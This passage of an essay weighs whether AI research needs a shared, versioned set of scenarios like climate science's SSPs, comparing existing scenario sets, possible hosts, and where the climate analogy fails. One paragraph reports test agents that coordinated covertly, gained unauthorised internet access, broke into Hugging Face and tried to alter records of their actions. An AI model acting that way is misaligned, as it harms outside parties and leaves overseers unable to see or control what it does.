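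Experts disagree about how much, if at all, integrated assessment models should change to account for justice. Low, Brutschin and colleagues interviewed 39 experts for *Expert perspectives on incorporating justice considerations into integrated assessment modelling*. Some suggestions were to improve the models or connect them to other models. Another, described by the research project ELEVATE, was to treat the models as one method among many, which would leave more questions about justice to other kinds of research.

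New authors may be enough if the omission comes from a scenario's instructions rather than from the model itself. Pachauri and colleagues point out that models minimise cost by default when a scenario doesn't specify how countries share the effort, although many could follow a different instruction. A team with more members from India or Kenya could write that instruction and run it on existing software, but would need to design it carefully. If the only rule were that everyone must have a decent standard of living, a model might place most of the cuts on people just above that standard and none on the richest.

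New authors can't so easily fix the omission of climate damage. When a model takes economic growth as an input, a flood can't reduce that growth unless someone changes the model. Armed conflict is an intermediate case, because modellers could add a pessimistic growth projection to the SSPs immediately but would need a new model to show war and poverty causing each other.

Outsiders may still be the most likely to notice what a model lacks. Buhaug and Vestby study war, and Kanitkar and Jayaraman study climate policy from the perspective of developing countries. A Nigerian economist could add a chapter on Lagos to a written AI scenario such as *AI 2027* within weeks. To add Lagos to GATE, which treats the world as one economy, the same economist would first have to divide the model into regions and decide who owns the computers.

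## Proposals for a shared set of AI scenarios

AI researchers have no common set of scenarios. Several organisations have published their own, so a Nigerian economist who wanted to add Lagos would first have to choose which to use. A few researchers have called for a standard set, though mainly to study AI's effect on the climate.

### What would make a set shared

A shared set would give many research groups the same assumptions and data. It would also need a known maintainer and a version history, so that two studies citing the same version could be sure they had used the same numbers. As of December 2026, no set of AI scenarios appears to meet all these conditions. The British government's set probably comes closest. According to the Government Office for Science, officials have used the set's first edition widely, but they all work for one government.

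A scientific panel does a different job, because it assesses other people's research. One such assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which techUK's *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026) describes as 200 pages by more than 100 experts, with 1,451 references. A one-off report such as *AI 2027* may have more readers than any panel's report, but its authors can stop updating it at any time. In a forecasting contest, people estimate how likely an event is, and their estimates are scored afterwards. This could help users of a shared set judge which scenario the world is following, but it wouldn't give them common data to work with.

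### Standard scenarios for AI and emissions

The most explicit proposal appeared in *Nature* in April 2024, in a commentary by Amy Luers, Jonathan Koomey and five co-authors. Koomey (2024), in *Our Nature commentary on AI scenarios, out today*, quotes its conclusion that sound decisions about AI and climate change require "a set of standard AI-driven emissions scenarios". The scenarios would be built around policies and estimate how AI's growth affects emissions under different assumptions. Owen Gaffney, another co-author, wanted an international consortium of climate researchers, policymakers and large technology companies to work on them, according to the Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Will AI help or harm the planet?* (2024). The companies have data that the others need, but they would also help write the scenarios used to judge their own emissions.

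*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, a 2026 preprint, offers a framework of this kind. Its researchers consulted 17 experts from universities, companies and other organisations, 12 of whom took part in workshops and surveys. The researchers used the experts' answers to set low, medium and high values for each variable. The high estimate of AI's electricity use in 2040 equals 26.9% of the world's electricity use in 2024, about eight times the low estimate of 3.2%.

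The researchers then combined these values into four scenarios and ran them through an integrated assessment model with 15 world regions.

- In AI Race, AI uses a great deal of electricity. It makes renewables, nuclear power and carbon capture much cheaper, but also makes fossil fuels much easier to extract.
- In AI Flop, AI uses little electricity and changes little else.
- In Climate-misaligned AI, electricity use is high, clean energy gains little, and people travel much more.
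- In Climate-aligned AI, electricity use is low, clean energy becomes much cheaper, and people travel less.

In the scenarios, total carbon dioxide emissions up to 2040 range from 11% above a baseline without AI to 1.4% below it, so the largest increase is about eight times the largest decrease. But the scenarios change many variables together, so comparing the aligned and misaligned ones doesn't show how much of the difference comes from electricity use and how much from travel.

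Other researchers would rather add AI to the existing climate scenarios. *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* (Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues, 2024) makes that case for the SSPs. In *Digitalisation impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, Wilson, Krey and colleagues call the current revision of the SSPs "an immediate opportunity" to include digital technology. They modelled four versions of SSP2, in which digital technology either helps or hinders climate goals, to a cautious or an extreme degree. In 2050 the world needs roughly twice as much electricity in the worst version as in the best. The abstract, published as *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, puts the risks from digital applications in transport and buildings at about five times those from data centres and other infrastructure. For example, a ride-hailing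 app could pose a greater risk by drawing people off buses than through the computers that run it.

That finding is a reason to have standard scenarios, because researchers who counted only data centres would miss most of the risk. But these frameworks cover energy and emissions, and an economist studying unemployment or a security researcher studying cyberattacks would need other variables.

### The Centre for Future Generations' reference scenarios

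The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) calls its five AI scenarios "reference scenarios" and cites the SSPs as one precedent for them. CFG began with 25 factors that could change important decisions and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. The nine include whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, whether anyone can download very powerful models, and whether at least 20 countries or regions have agreed to restrict AI development.

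Each factor is either yes or no, so the nine factors produce 512 (2⁹) combinations. CFG's researchers discarded combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They worked through small groups of factors, which is efficient because ruling out one pair of values removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. For example, they ruled out an escalating arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research. They then sorted the remaining combinations into about ten types of future, which became five stories with two endings each.

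This method is much easier to inspect than a story written from intuition, and inspecting it reveals problems. For example, CFG defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year in its list of factors, but as at least a year in its account of the discarded combinations. A maintainer with outside users would probably hear about such a mistake quickly and could correct it in the next version.

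CFG doesn't claim that others can replicate the method everywhere, and it closed the content in April 2025. CFG took part in the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group in which researchers from civil society organisations criticised one another's scenarios. Convergence Analysis, which set out its own plan for scenario research in *AI Clarity*, founded the network. The network could be the start of a community that maintains a shared set, but CFG describes it as a study group without common data.

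### How the Anthropic scenarios work

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) supplies the numbers that most AI scenarios lack. This working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, models the American economy up to the start of 2030.

The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks. It first calculates the share of work that people do with AI by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of those tasks for which people use it. In mid-2026 these shares were 14% and 10%, so people used AI for about 1.4% of the work. Each scenario sets higher values for 2030, and the model connects them to the 2026 values with an S-shaped curve.

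In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 50% of tasks and people use it on 60% of those, so it affects 30% of work. It more than doubles productivity in that work, a gain of 0.8 on the model's logarithmic scale. Labour earns 60% of income, so economy-wide productivity rises by roughly 0.30 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 14%. The full model gives 13.4%. GDP rises by more than productivity because higher returns attract investment in computers and other capital.

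The model then calculates the effects on workers. In the extreme scenario, AI replaces the worker in 90% of its uses and creates no new tasks for people. In the modest one, it replaces the worker in half of its uses, and one new task appears for every two it takes over. Wages in office and professional jobs adjust slowly, so employers also cut jobs. Displaced workers look for work in other fields, such as construction or care, and unemployment rises if they leave faster than other occupations can absorb them. In the extreme scenario, their searches outside their old occupations are less than a quarter as effective as in normal times.

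| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those on which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
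| Unemployment among office and professional workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

*Values for the start of 2030.*

Some results depend heavily on assumptions that have nothing to do with AI. If wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, unemployment among office and professional workers would be only 2.6%, but their pay would be 42% lower than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that economists have no agreed figure for how fast wages adjust. The average wage in that scenario could range from 9% lower than it would be without AI to 30% higher, depending on how easily the economy can add capital.

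The three scenarios also change AI's power and its disruptiveness together, so they leave out an important case that Korinek and colleagues describe in a footnote. In that case, AI advances as in the substantial scenario but displaces workers as in the extreme one, and capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2%, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is slightly higher than without AI, so workers as a whole do worse in the footnote's case than in any of the three named scenarios. Anyone can try such combinations in the public online version of the model, but most readers will probably see only the three scenarios.

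Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran the answers through the model. The median result was a GDP 8.6% higher in 2030, almost the same as in the substantial scenario, which is the middle one. The middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 19%. These results show only what the public expects, so they don't establish that the substantial scenario is the likely one. The median respondent also expected AI to be more capable than that scenario assumes, but to replace workers less often.

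The model covers only the United States and leaves out catastrophic accidents, financial crises and rapid progress in robotics. In the model, AI speeds up research only slightly, which Korinek and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

### Four candidates for common use

| | OECD | British government | CFG | Anthropic Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 2030 | 2030 | about 2029 | start of 2030 |
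| Numerical data | scores from 1 to 5 for nine abilities | scores for capability and adoption | nine yes-or-no factors behind the stories | monthly paths for output, wages and jobs |
| Openness | anyone may reuse and adapt it with credit | open government licence | free to read, with a published method | free to read, with an online model |
| Revision | first edition, evidence to October 2025 | second edition, June 2026 | content closed in April 2025 | first version, September 2026 |
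| Independence | staff of an intergovernmental body | one government's science office | think tank | institute of an AI company |

The OECD set has the best terms for sharing, because its licence lets anyone translate or change the scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues also received comments from nine national delegations, including those of Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. But the scores come from a trial version of the OECD's indicators, and economists can't use a score such as 3 for creativity as an input to a model of wages.

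The Anthropic set has the opposite strengths. An economist could use its figures immediately, but a security researcher would find almost nothing useful in the set. Some of its inputs also come from the company's own product. The estimate that AI can affect 14% of tasks is based on how people use Claude at work, which Korinek and colleagues acknowledge is only a proxy for AI use in general.

Only the British set has been revised, and the process was slow. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is dated January 2024, but the government published it in April 2025, 15 months later. The second edition followed after another 14 months. All five names changed, from ones such as "AI Disappoints" and "AI 'Wild West'" to less loaded ones such as "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". An official who had tested a plan against the old set would have to work out which new scenario, if any, corresponds to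 each old one.

CFG's set covers the widest range of political outcomes, including an arms race and a binding treaty. Its stories would help people design exercises for ministers, but researchers would have to add most of the numbers.

### Possible hosts

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members come from all five UN regions, seems a natural candidate to work on shared AI scenarios. Its *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, including the science of AI and its "trajectories". The panel will report every year and also plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues. Its next report is for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

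The panel describes its work as an evidence-based assessment, and a brief comparing existing scenario sets would fit that description well. Writing or commissioning a set would go beyond assessment and recreate the conflict of interest that the IPCC escaped in 2006. The panel's political support is also uncertain. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, warned that President Trump's remarks at the United Nations in September 2025 might jeopardize the panel's role.

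*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) considers who could host an annual assessment of advanced AI, and its candidates could host scenarios too. The network of government AI safety institutes has the expertise but an uncertain future. The OECD has done similar work, but its membership is limited. The International Science Council is less politically contentious but has weaker funding. It has relevant experience from sponsoring the World Climate Research Programme.

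Pouget and colleagues conclude that no single body can be fast, rigorous and politically accepted at once. Governments trust a process more if they take part in it, but line-by-line government approval contributes to the IPCC's cycle of five to seven years. An AI scenario set produced at that speed would be obsolete before governments approved it. This delay is a strong argument for letting researchers maintain the scenarios and asking governments only to comment.

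Bommasani instead suggests NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, as the venue for scientific consensus on AI policy. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, and the conference's size and reputation would also help a scenario set. But Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI industry funding and that industry figures help lead it. AI researchers also have no special expertise in labour markets or diplomacy, which would be the subject of half of any useful set.

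The most suitable host would probably be a small consortium of universities and research institutes, similar to the IAMC in climate research, funded by several governments and foundations. The UN panel could then assess the studies that use the consortium's scenarios.

### A minimal design

A first version could have four scenarios that combine the speed of AI progress with how much people use AI: Slow progress, low use; Medium progress, low use; Medium progress, high use; and Fast progress, high use. Two scenarios share the medium speed, so readers who want a default can't just pick the middle one. The names describe the assumptions without words such as "flop" or "extreme". Even a mild name can mislead. The OECD's "Progress Continues", for example, sounds like what will happen if nothing changes.

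Here is how one entry might look. It is an illustration, and the figures aren't a forecast.

*Medium progress, low use (version 1.0, December 2026).* AI keeps improving at its recent rate. By 2030 the best models can complete computer-based projects that take a skilled person several months. Employers use them mainly for drafting, coding and analysis, and staff still approve decisions. Countries without large data centres rent access from American or Chinese companies. Governments keep the laws in force on 1 December 2026 and add none.

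| Variable | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch AI's index | 174 | 202 | 230 |
| Cost of a job that needs a score of 174 | $100 | $0.59 | $0.0035 |
| Computing capacity of AI chips added in the year (2026 = 1) | 1 | 6.3 | 39 |
| Share of American work tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4.5% | 10% |
| How often the best model cheats in a standard test | 2026 level | 2026 level | 2026 level |

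The first three rows extend the trends of 14 points, a 13-fold fall and 2.5-fold growth a year. For 2030, the fourth row multiplies the 50% capability in the Anthropic model's extreme scenario by the 20% use in its modest one, which gives 10%. The neighbouring scenario, "Medium progress, high use", would change only that row, to 50% × 60%, or 30%. Any difference between studies of the two scenarios would then come from how much people use AI.

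The table leaves out unemployment and cyberattacks because researchers would use the scenarios to study them. Several modelling teams would turn each storyline into detailed figures, and the maintainer would name one run as the marker. Anyone could download all the runs, and teams would keep the rights to their own data, as IAMC allows for climate scenarios.

The maintainer would publish a new version every December with a list of changes, and keep the old versions online so that researchers could reproduce earlier studies. Climate researchers are moving in this direction. *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways* describes a collection with planned annual releases. The paper started with more than 1,500 scenarios, but only a minority still matched the trends of the past decade. After further checks, it based its results on 162.

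A rule for retiring scenarios should be set before anyone has a reason to dispute it. IAMC publishes thresholds for flagging climate scenarios that don't match historical data, with an allowance for the unusual year of 2020. For the entry above, the rule could allow progress from half to double the assumed rate. The maintainer would flag the scenario if the best score in late 2027 were outside the range of 181 to 202, and retire it if the best score in late 2028 were also outside its range, 188 to 230. Requiring a second miss would prevent the scenario from being retired because of one unusual model.

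The rule needs one exception, for the scenario in which AI progress stalls. That scenario will fail the test every year until AI does stall, and by then the maintainer would have retired it. Each new version should therefore restart it from current AI abilities, much as climate modellers start each new set of scenarios from recorded emissions.

### The case against a standard set

A standard set could make experts appear to agree when they don't. Hobbs and colleagues report that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict AI progress, and that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the four OECD scenarios. But when an official body publishes four scenarios, readers may assume that experts have ruled out all others. Bommasani points to the IPCC's practice of publishing dissenting comments, which would help. Each AI scenario could include a short statement by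 a critic, but people who download only the data won't read it.

Herding is a more serious danger, because it affects even people who understand the scenarios. Suppose 50 government agencies plan for the future, and any set of four scenarios has an 80% chance of including something close to what happens. If all 50 use the same set, there is a 20% chance that all of them will be unprepared. If each writes its own set and their mistakes are unrelated, about ten will be unprepared whatever happens, and the other 40 can help them. The average number of failures is the same, but a country can cope with ten much more easily than with 50. Real agencies read the same news and would share many mistakes anyway, so the advantage of separate sets is smaller than this example suggests.

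AI companies and governments would also have reasons to influence the set. A company might prefer scenarios in which safeguards work and regulation adds little, while a government might want its rival's progress to look alarming. The maintainer would still need evidence from the companies, because they hold much of the best evidence. Pouget and colleagues note that relying strictly on peer-reviewed research would rule out the most current information. The maintainer could at least require that no variable depend on a single company's data. The Anthropic model's estimate of affected tasks would not meet that requirement.

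The loss of variety is the hardest problem to fix, because a set must leave out some futures to be small enough to use. CFG left out futures in which powerful downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse, judging them plausible but less relevant to policy. A government that relied on the set to decide whether to restrict such models would see their dangers but no future in which those dangers didn't materialise.

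Open submission doesn't guarantee variety either. In *Key Benchmarks of Global Emissions Scenarios 2025*, Scheifinger, Riahi and colleagues (2026) found that most climate scenarios still rely on narratives close to SSP1 and SSP2. An AI consortium could set aside part of its budget for scenarios that contradict the standard set, written by people outside the teams that wrote it.

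## Where the comparison between climate and AI fails

The case for a shared set of AI scenarios depends on an analogy that its supporters rarely spell out. It has three premises:

- Climate change and advanced AI are both global problems that develop over many years and depend on policies nobody has adopted yet.
- Shared scenarios helped climate research.
- A method that helped with one such problem will help with another.

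If all three are true, shared scenarios would help AI research too. The Centre for Future Generations uses a mild version of this argument when it cites the SSPs as a reason to place AI within wider patterns of governance, inequality and sustainability.

There is good evidence that shared scenarios helped climate research. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that the ScenarioMIP runs were by far the most used scenario simulations in CMIP's sixth round and were central to the IPCC's volume on physical science. We can't rerun those years without shared scenarios to measure the benefit, but using the same emissions in different climate models did let researchers compare the models directly.

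The comparison's weak point is its assumption that the climate scenario method will also work for AI. The method may depend on features of the climate problem that AI lacks, and at least five features are candidates.

### A tested model in the middle

Climate modellers can use physics to calculate warming from emissions, and check their models against more than a century of measured temperatures. People who disagree about politics can therefore roughly agree on how much warming a given emissions path would cause.

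Nobody has an accepted way to calculate harm from a level of AI capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) plots five published futures for world output per person up to 2050. (This O'Neill is an economist in Barcelona, not the co-author of the SSPs.) They range from an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, to human extinction. In the low estimates, AI adds a few percent to output over a decade. The futures differ mainly because AI researchers expect AI with general human-level ability, while most economists don't. The paper describes economic models of AI as "still in their infancy" and focused mainly on the automation of work. Epoch AI's GATE, for example, calculates economic output but not the chance of a cyberattack or of losing control of a model.

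A defender of the analogy can answer that climate research has no accepted model of harm either. Climate physics can project variables such as temperature and rainfall, but not the economic damage they cause. Estimates of that damage are so uncertain that a single study, since retracted, roughly tripled the central banks' figure for 2050. The scenarios were still useful because researchers could agree on the warming while disagreeing about the damage. AI researchers could likewise agree on a level of capability while disagreeing about its effects.

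AI researchers would have much less to share than climate researchers do. A climate simulation gives a crop scientist a detailed map of future heat and rain that she couldn't have produced herself. An AI scenario would give her a list of assumptions that she could have written in an afternoon, so it would help her only if other people used the same list.

Open data, common inputs and running several models on the same scenario are still worthwhile for AI. Running several models matters more when nobody has tested any of them properly. A single measure such as radiative forcing is not worth adopting, because forcing was useful only as long as physics connected it to the climate. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for independent teams to test influential AI forecasting models as hard as scientists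 test climate models. The tests would include comparing the forecasting models' predictions with what happens.

### Six years against a few months

Climate modellers run a new round of common simulations every six to seven years, according to Hausfather. Many of their inputs change slowly enough for that schedule to work. The SSPs are almost a decade old, and the updated figures behind the 2026 scenarios put income per person in 2100 between 10% and 25% lower than the original figures did. A study that used the original figures is out of date but probably still of some use.

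AI changes much faster than the climate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. ScenarioMIP spent 15 months designing its 2026 scenarios before any team started modelling. At that rate, the length of the tasks AI can complete would double five times in 15 months, from one working day to 32.

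Expert opinion also changes quickly. Sarma and colleagues compare two large surveys, conducted a year apart, that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer moved from 2060 to 2047.

Much of the delay in climate research comes from producing emissions data and running large simulations, and AI scenarios may need neither. Climate researchers also release some data before it is final. *Harmonized Emissions of the IAM ScenarioMIP projections for CMIP7* (2026), the emissions data for the new scenarios, appeared in April as version 0.2, so anyone who used it can state exactly which numbers they had and replace them later. A yearly set of AI scenarios is therefore quite feasible.

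More frequent updates keep a shared set of AI scenarios current, but they also make studies harder to compare, which was the reason for sharing the set. A labour economist might take two years to collect data and publish a study, by which time the scenario it used would be two versions old.

Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They want analysts to follow several indicators continuously and decide in advance which results would change their plans. One of their examples is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did largely by itself, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. That isn't quite the same measure, but it shows that a threshold that seems distant can become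 close within months.

Version numbers are therefore more important for AI than for climate, and the maintainer should be ready to publish new versions between the yearly ones. Slow consensus or a century-long horizon would defeat the purpose. Climate scenarios need long horizons because carbon dioxide stays in the air and ice sheets take centuries to respond, and ScenarioMIP extends its scenarios as far as 2500 to study these effects. AI scenarios have no comparable physical reason to run so long, and their numbers would mean little beyond five or ten years.

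AI may shorten the horizon of climate scenarios. In *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?*, Rylander (2024) reports three possibilities Henrik Carlsen sees for climate research. Researchers might give up long-range social scenarios as too uncertain, build flexible ones from a database of factors, or use AI to help write them.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In a climate scenario, society determines emissions and emissions determine warming, but the warming doesn't change society. With AI, the outcome affects its own cause, because companies use AI to build better AI.

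Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the simplest equation for such a loop. With the exponent written as p, it is:

dA/dt = k × A^p

A is the ability or efficiency of AI, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. The constant k sets the initial pace, and p is how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. If p is 1, AI that is twice as good improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before.

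Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate that Chan and colleagues use for the efficiency of training AI models.

| Exponent p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 7.6 years | 38 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 3.8 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |

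The three cases would be hard to tell apart at first, since the second doubling takes 3.9 to 5.2 months in all of them. By the twentieth doubling, the slowest case is 35 years behind the fastest.

Nobody knows p accurately enough to choose between these rows. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives a p of about 1.4. At that value, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months if AI did all the research and a shortage of computing power didn't hold it back. But for two of the three areas, the range of uncertainty includes values below 1, at which progress slows down. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher.

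Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close AI companies are to the point where progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. In their model, this happens if each extra point on Epoch AI's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with AI, after the company's models had gained roughly 16 points. That is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded, whereas 15% a point would have made them about nine times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their speed, but also that the benefit of each point is rising. Their best guess is that AI companies haven't reached the threshold but could soon.

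If p is 1.2, the equation produces infinitely capable AI after 35 months, which is impossible. Ord shows that growth can become infinite only if the time each trip around the loop takes shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the table's bottom row, the last ten doublings take about six and a half months, enough for two such runs, so each run would have to produce a 32-fold improvement. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would come in steps and eventually reach a limit.

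Treating AI progress as one quantity is also questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, under the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. The paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it produces with a given amount of computing power. Running more copies of an AI that is mediocre at research produces more research but may never produce the idea that a better AI would have had.

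Climate scenarios are useful even though they leave out how warming affects the economy, so AI scenario writers could reasonably fix a path for AI capability and let other researchers study its effects. Someone projecting AI's effects on hospitals in 2029 needs to know what AI can do by then, but not how much of the research behind it was automated.

This works for studies of impacts but not for studies of policies that affect AI research. Suppose a government requires people to approve every major research decision at AI companies, and this lowers p from 1.2 to 1. In the table, the tenth doubling comes 1.6 years later and the twentieth almost five years later. In a scenario with a fixed path for capability, the same policy would not delay either doubling.

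A declared baseline is still useful, but for AI it should state how much of the research AI does and what value of p the writers assumed. A fixed path can't serve every AI study the way it serves climate studies.

### Companies that hold the facts and read the scenarios

Researchers who study the feedback in AI depend on AI companies for data, whereas climate scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air without relying on oil companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI to do research, which is one of the numbers their calculation needs. They ask companies to publish this figure, along with what the companies spend on staff and experiments.

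Chan and colleagues say that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. Sarma and colleagues say that no company wants to be the first to disclose its figures, because they could help competitors or draw regulators' attention.

AI companies may also act on the scenarios written about them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy to AI. People respond to their interpretation of a situation, and their responses can make that interpretation true. Suppose a widely read scenario describes a rival company that is two months behind and unwilling to slow down for safety. A company that believes this may cut short its own safety tests. The rival notices and does the same, starting the race that the scenario described.

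Governments could react similarly. Chan and colleagues warn that if one country seemed likely to gain a decisive military lead, its rivals might threaten or take preemptive action. A convincing scenario of explosive AI progress could therefore raise the risk of conflict even if that progress never happened.

Optimistic scenarios also influence what happens. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) describes how promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that help bring it about. It adds that the people closest to a technology may claim the authority to say which futures are possible. A scenario set that took its assumptions from AI companies would strengthen that claim.

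A scenario can also be self-defeating. If it describes thieves stealing a powerful model, the developer may improve its security and prevent the theft. Critics will then say that the scenario was wrong, although it may have been the most useful one in the set. Scenarios could also affect AI models, since developers train these models on large amounts of public text, which may include stories about how AI behaves.

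Climate scenarios can also influence the outcomes they describe. Campaigners complained that oil companies could use the IEA's central scenario to justify the new fields that would make it come true. But billions of people and thousands of firms determine the world's emissions, and no single reader of RCP8.5 could raise coal use tenfold. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI. One of them acting alone may not change much, since forecasters expected Anthropic's six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. But if all of them read the same scenario, they could change course in the same month.

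Open data will require laws or contracts because voluntary sharing hasn't produced enough of it. A declared baseline should specify how companies and governments respond to warnings, including those from scenarios. When the maintainer retires a scenario that didn't come true, they should record whether anyone acted to prevent it.

### Outcomes without a middle

A few climate scenarios can represent many futures because most results change gradually. If the world warms by 2.5 °C, the heatwaves will probably be worse than at 2 °C and milder than at 3 °C. Some AI outcomes have no intermediate case. Developers either keep or lose control of a powerful model, and if they lose control, they may not be able to regain it.

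Chan and colleagues describe a warning from 2026, when OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. More capable agents might keep running outside their developer's computers, where they would be hard to contain.

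Averages describe such risks poorly. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI doubles the world's output and a 10% chance that it destroys civilisation and reduces output to zero. The average is an 80% increase, which won't happen in either case. A "medium" scenario built around that figure would look like good news. The chart by O'Neill and colleagues has a similar problem, because it shows human extinction as a line for output per person, which has no meaning once there are no people.

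Climate change can also cause sudden or irreversible losses, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Researchers estimate the probability of many sudden events, such as floods, within each scenario. AI researchers can do this for events that happen often enough to count, such as cyberattacks. They have no such record for estimating the probability of a permanent loss of control, and if one happened, a scenario's figures for later years would be meaningless.

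Branching stories suit these outcomes better. They follow one history up to a decision or an accident and then describe each possible result, as *AI 2027* does with its two endings. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests testing strategies against "threat models" (how a catastrophe could happen) and "theories of victory" (how people could avoid one). It acknowledges that threat models are difficult to specify. But a government doesn't need an exact probability to prefer a strategy that helps in most branches.

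Each branch still needs a stated baseline that lists the policies in force when the scenarios diverge. AI scenarios can keep an evenly spaced range from Low to High for gradual changes, such as growth in computing capacity, but not for the outcomes people fear most.

### Other methods to borrow

Bank supervisors use scenarios in a way that avoids several of these problems. In its stress tests, the US Federal Reserve invents a recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and share prices, and estimates how much each large bank would lose in it. The recession has to be severe and coherent, but nobody has to show that it is likely.

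An AI regulator could give every leading developer the same simulated emergency, such as a stolen model or a group of agents that escapes from a test, and measure how long each takes to notice and respond. This would produce comparable evidence from the companies that have the facts. The regulator would need legal powers to demand information, which bank supervisors have and most AI regulators don't. Companies might also prepare for the test instead of the danger. The Federal Reserve long kept the details of its stress-test models confidential, partly to stop banks from doing this.

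Military planners also prepare for events without agreeing on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues cite a conflict over Taiwan and an attack like the one on 11 September 2001, and recommend treating advanced AI the same way. Chan and colleagues suggest war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Such exercises can show officials that two agencies each expect the other to act, but they produce little data that others can use.

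Pandemic researchers have come closest to a climate-style system that works quickly. From December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub gave several teams the same assumptions about matters such as vaccination and new variants. The teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths several months ahead. The organisers combined the results, then repeated the exercise with new assumptions.

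*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) found that the hub's scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before new variants invalidated their assumptions. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model. A scenario that lasts 22 weeks would be useless for planning a sea wall, but it could help a government prepare for the next generation of AI models. However, the hub could check its projections against regular counts of hospital admissions and deaths, whereas nobody yet collects comparable figures on the harm AI does.
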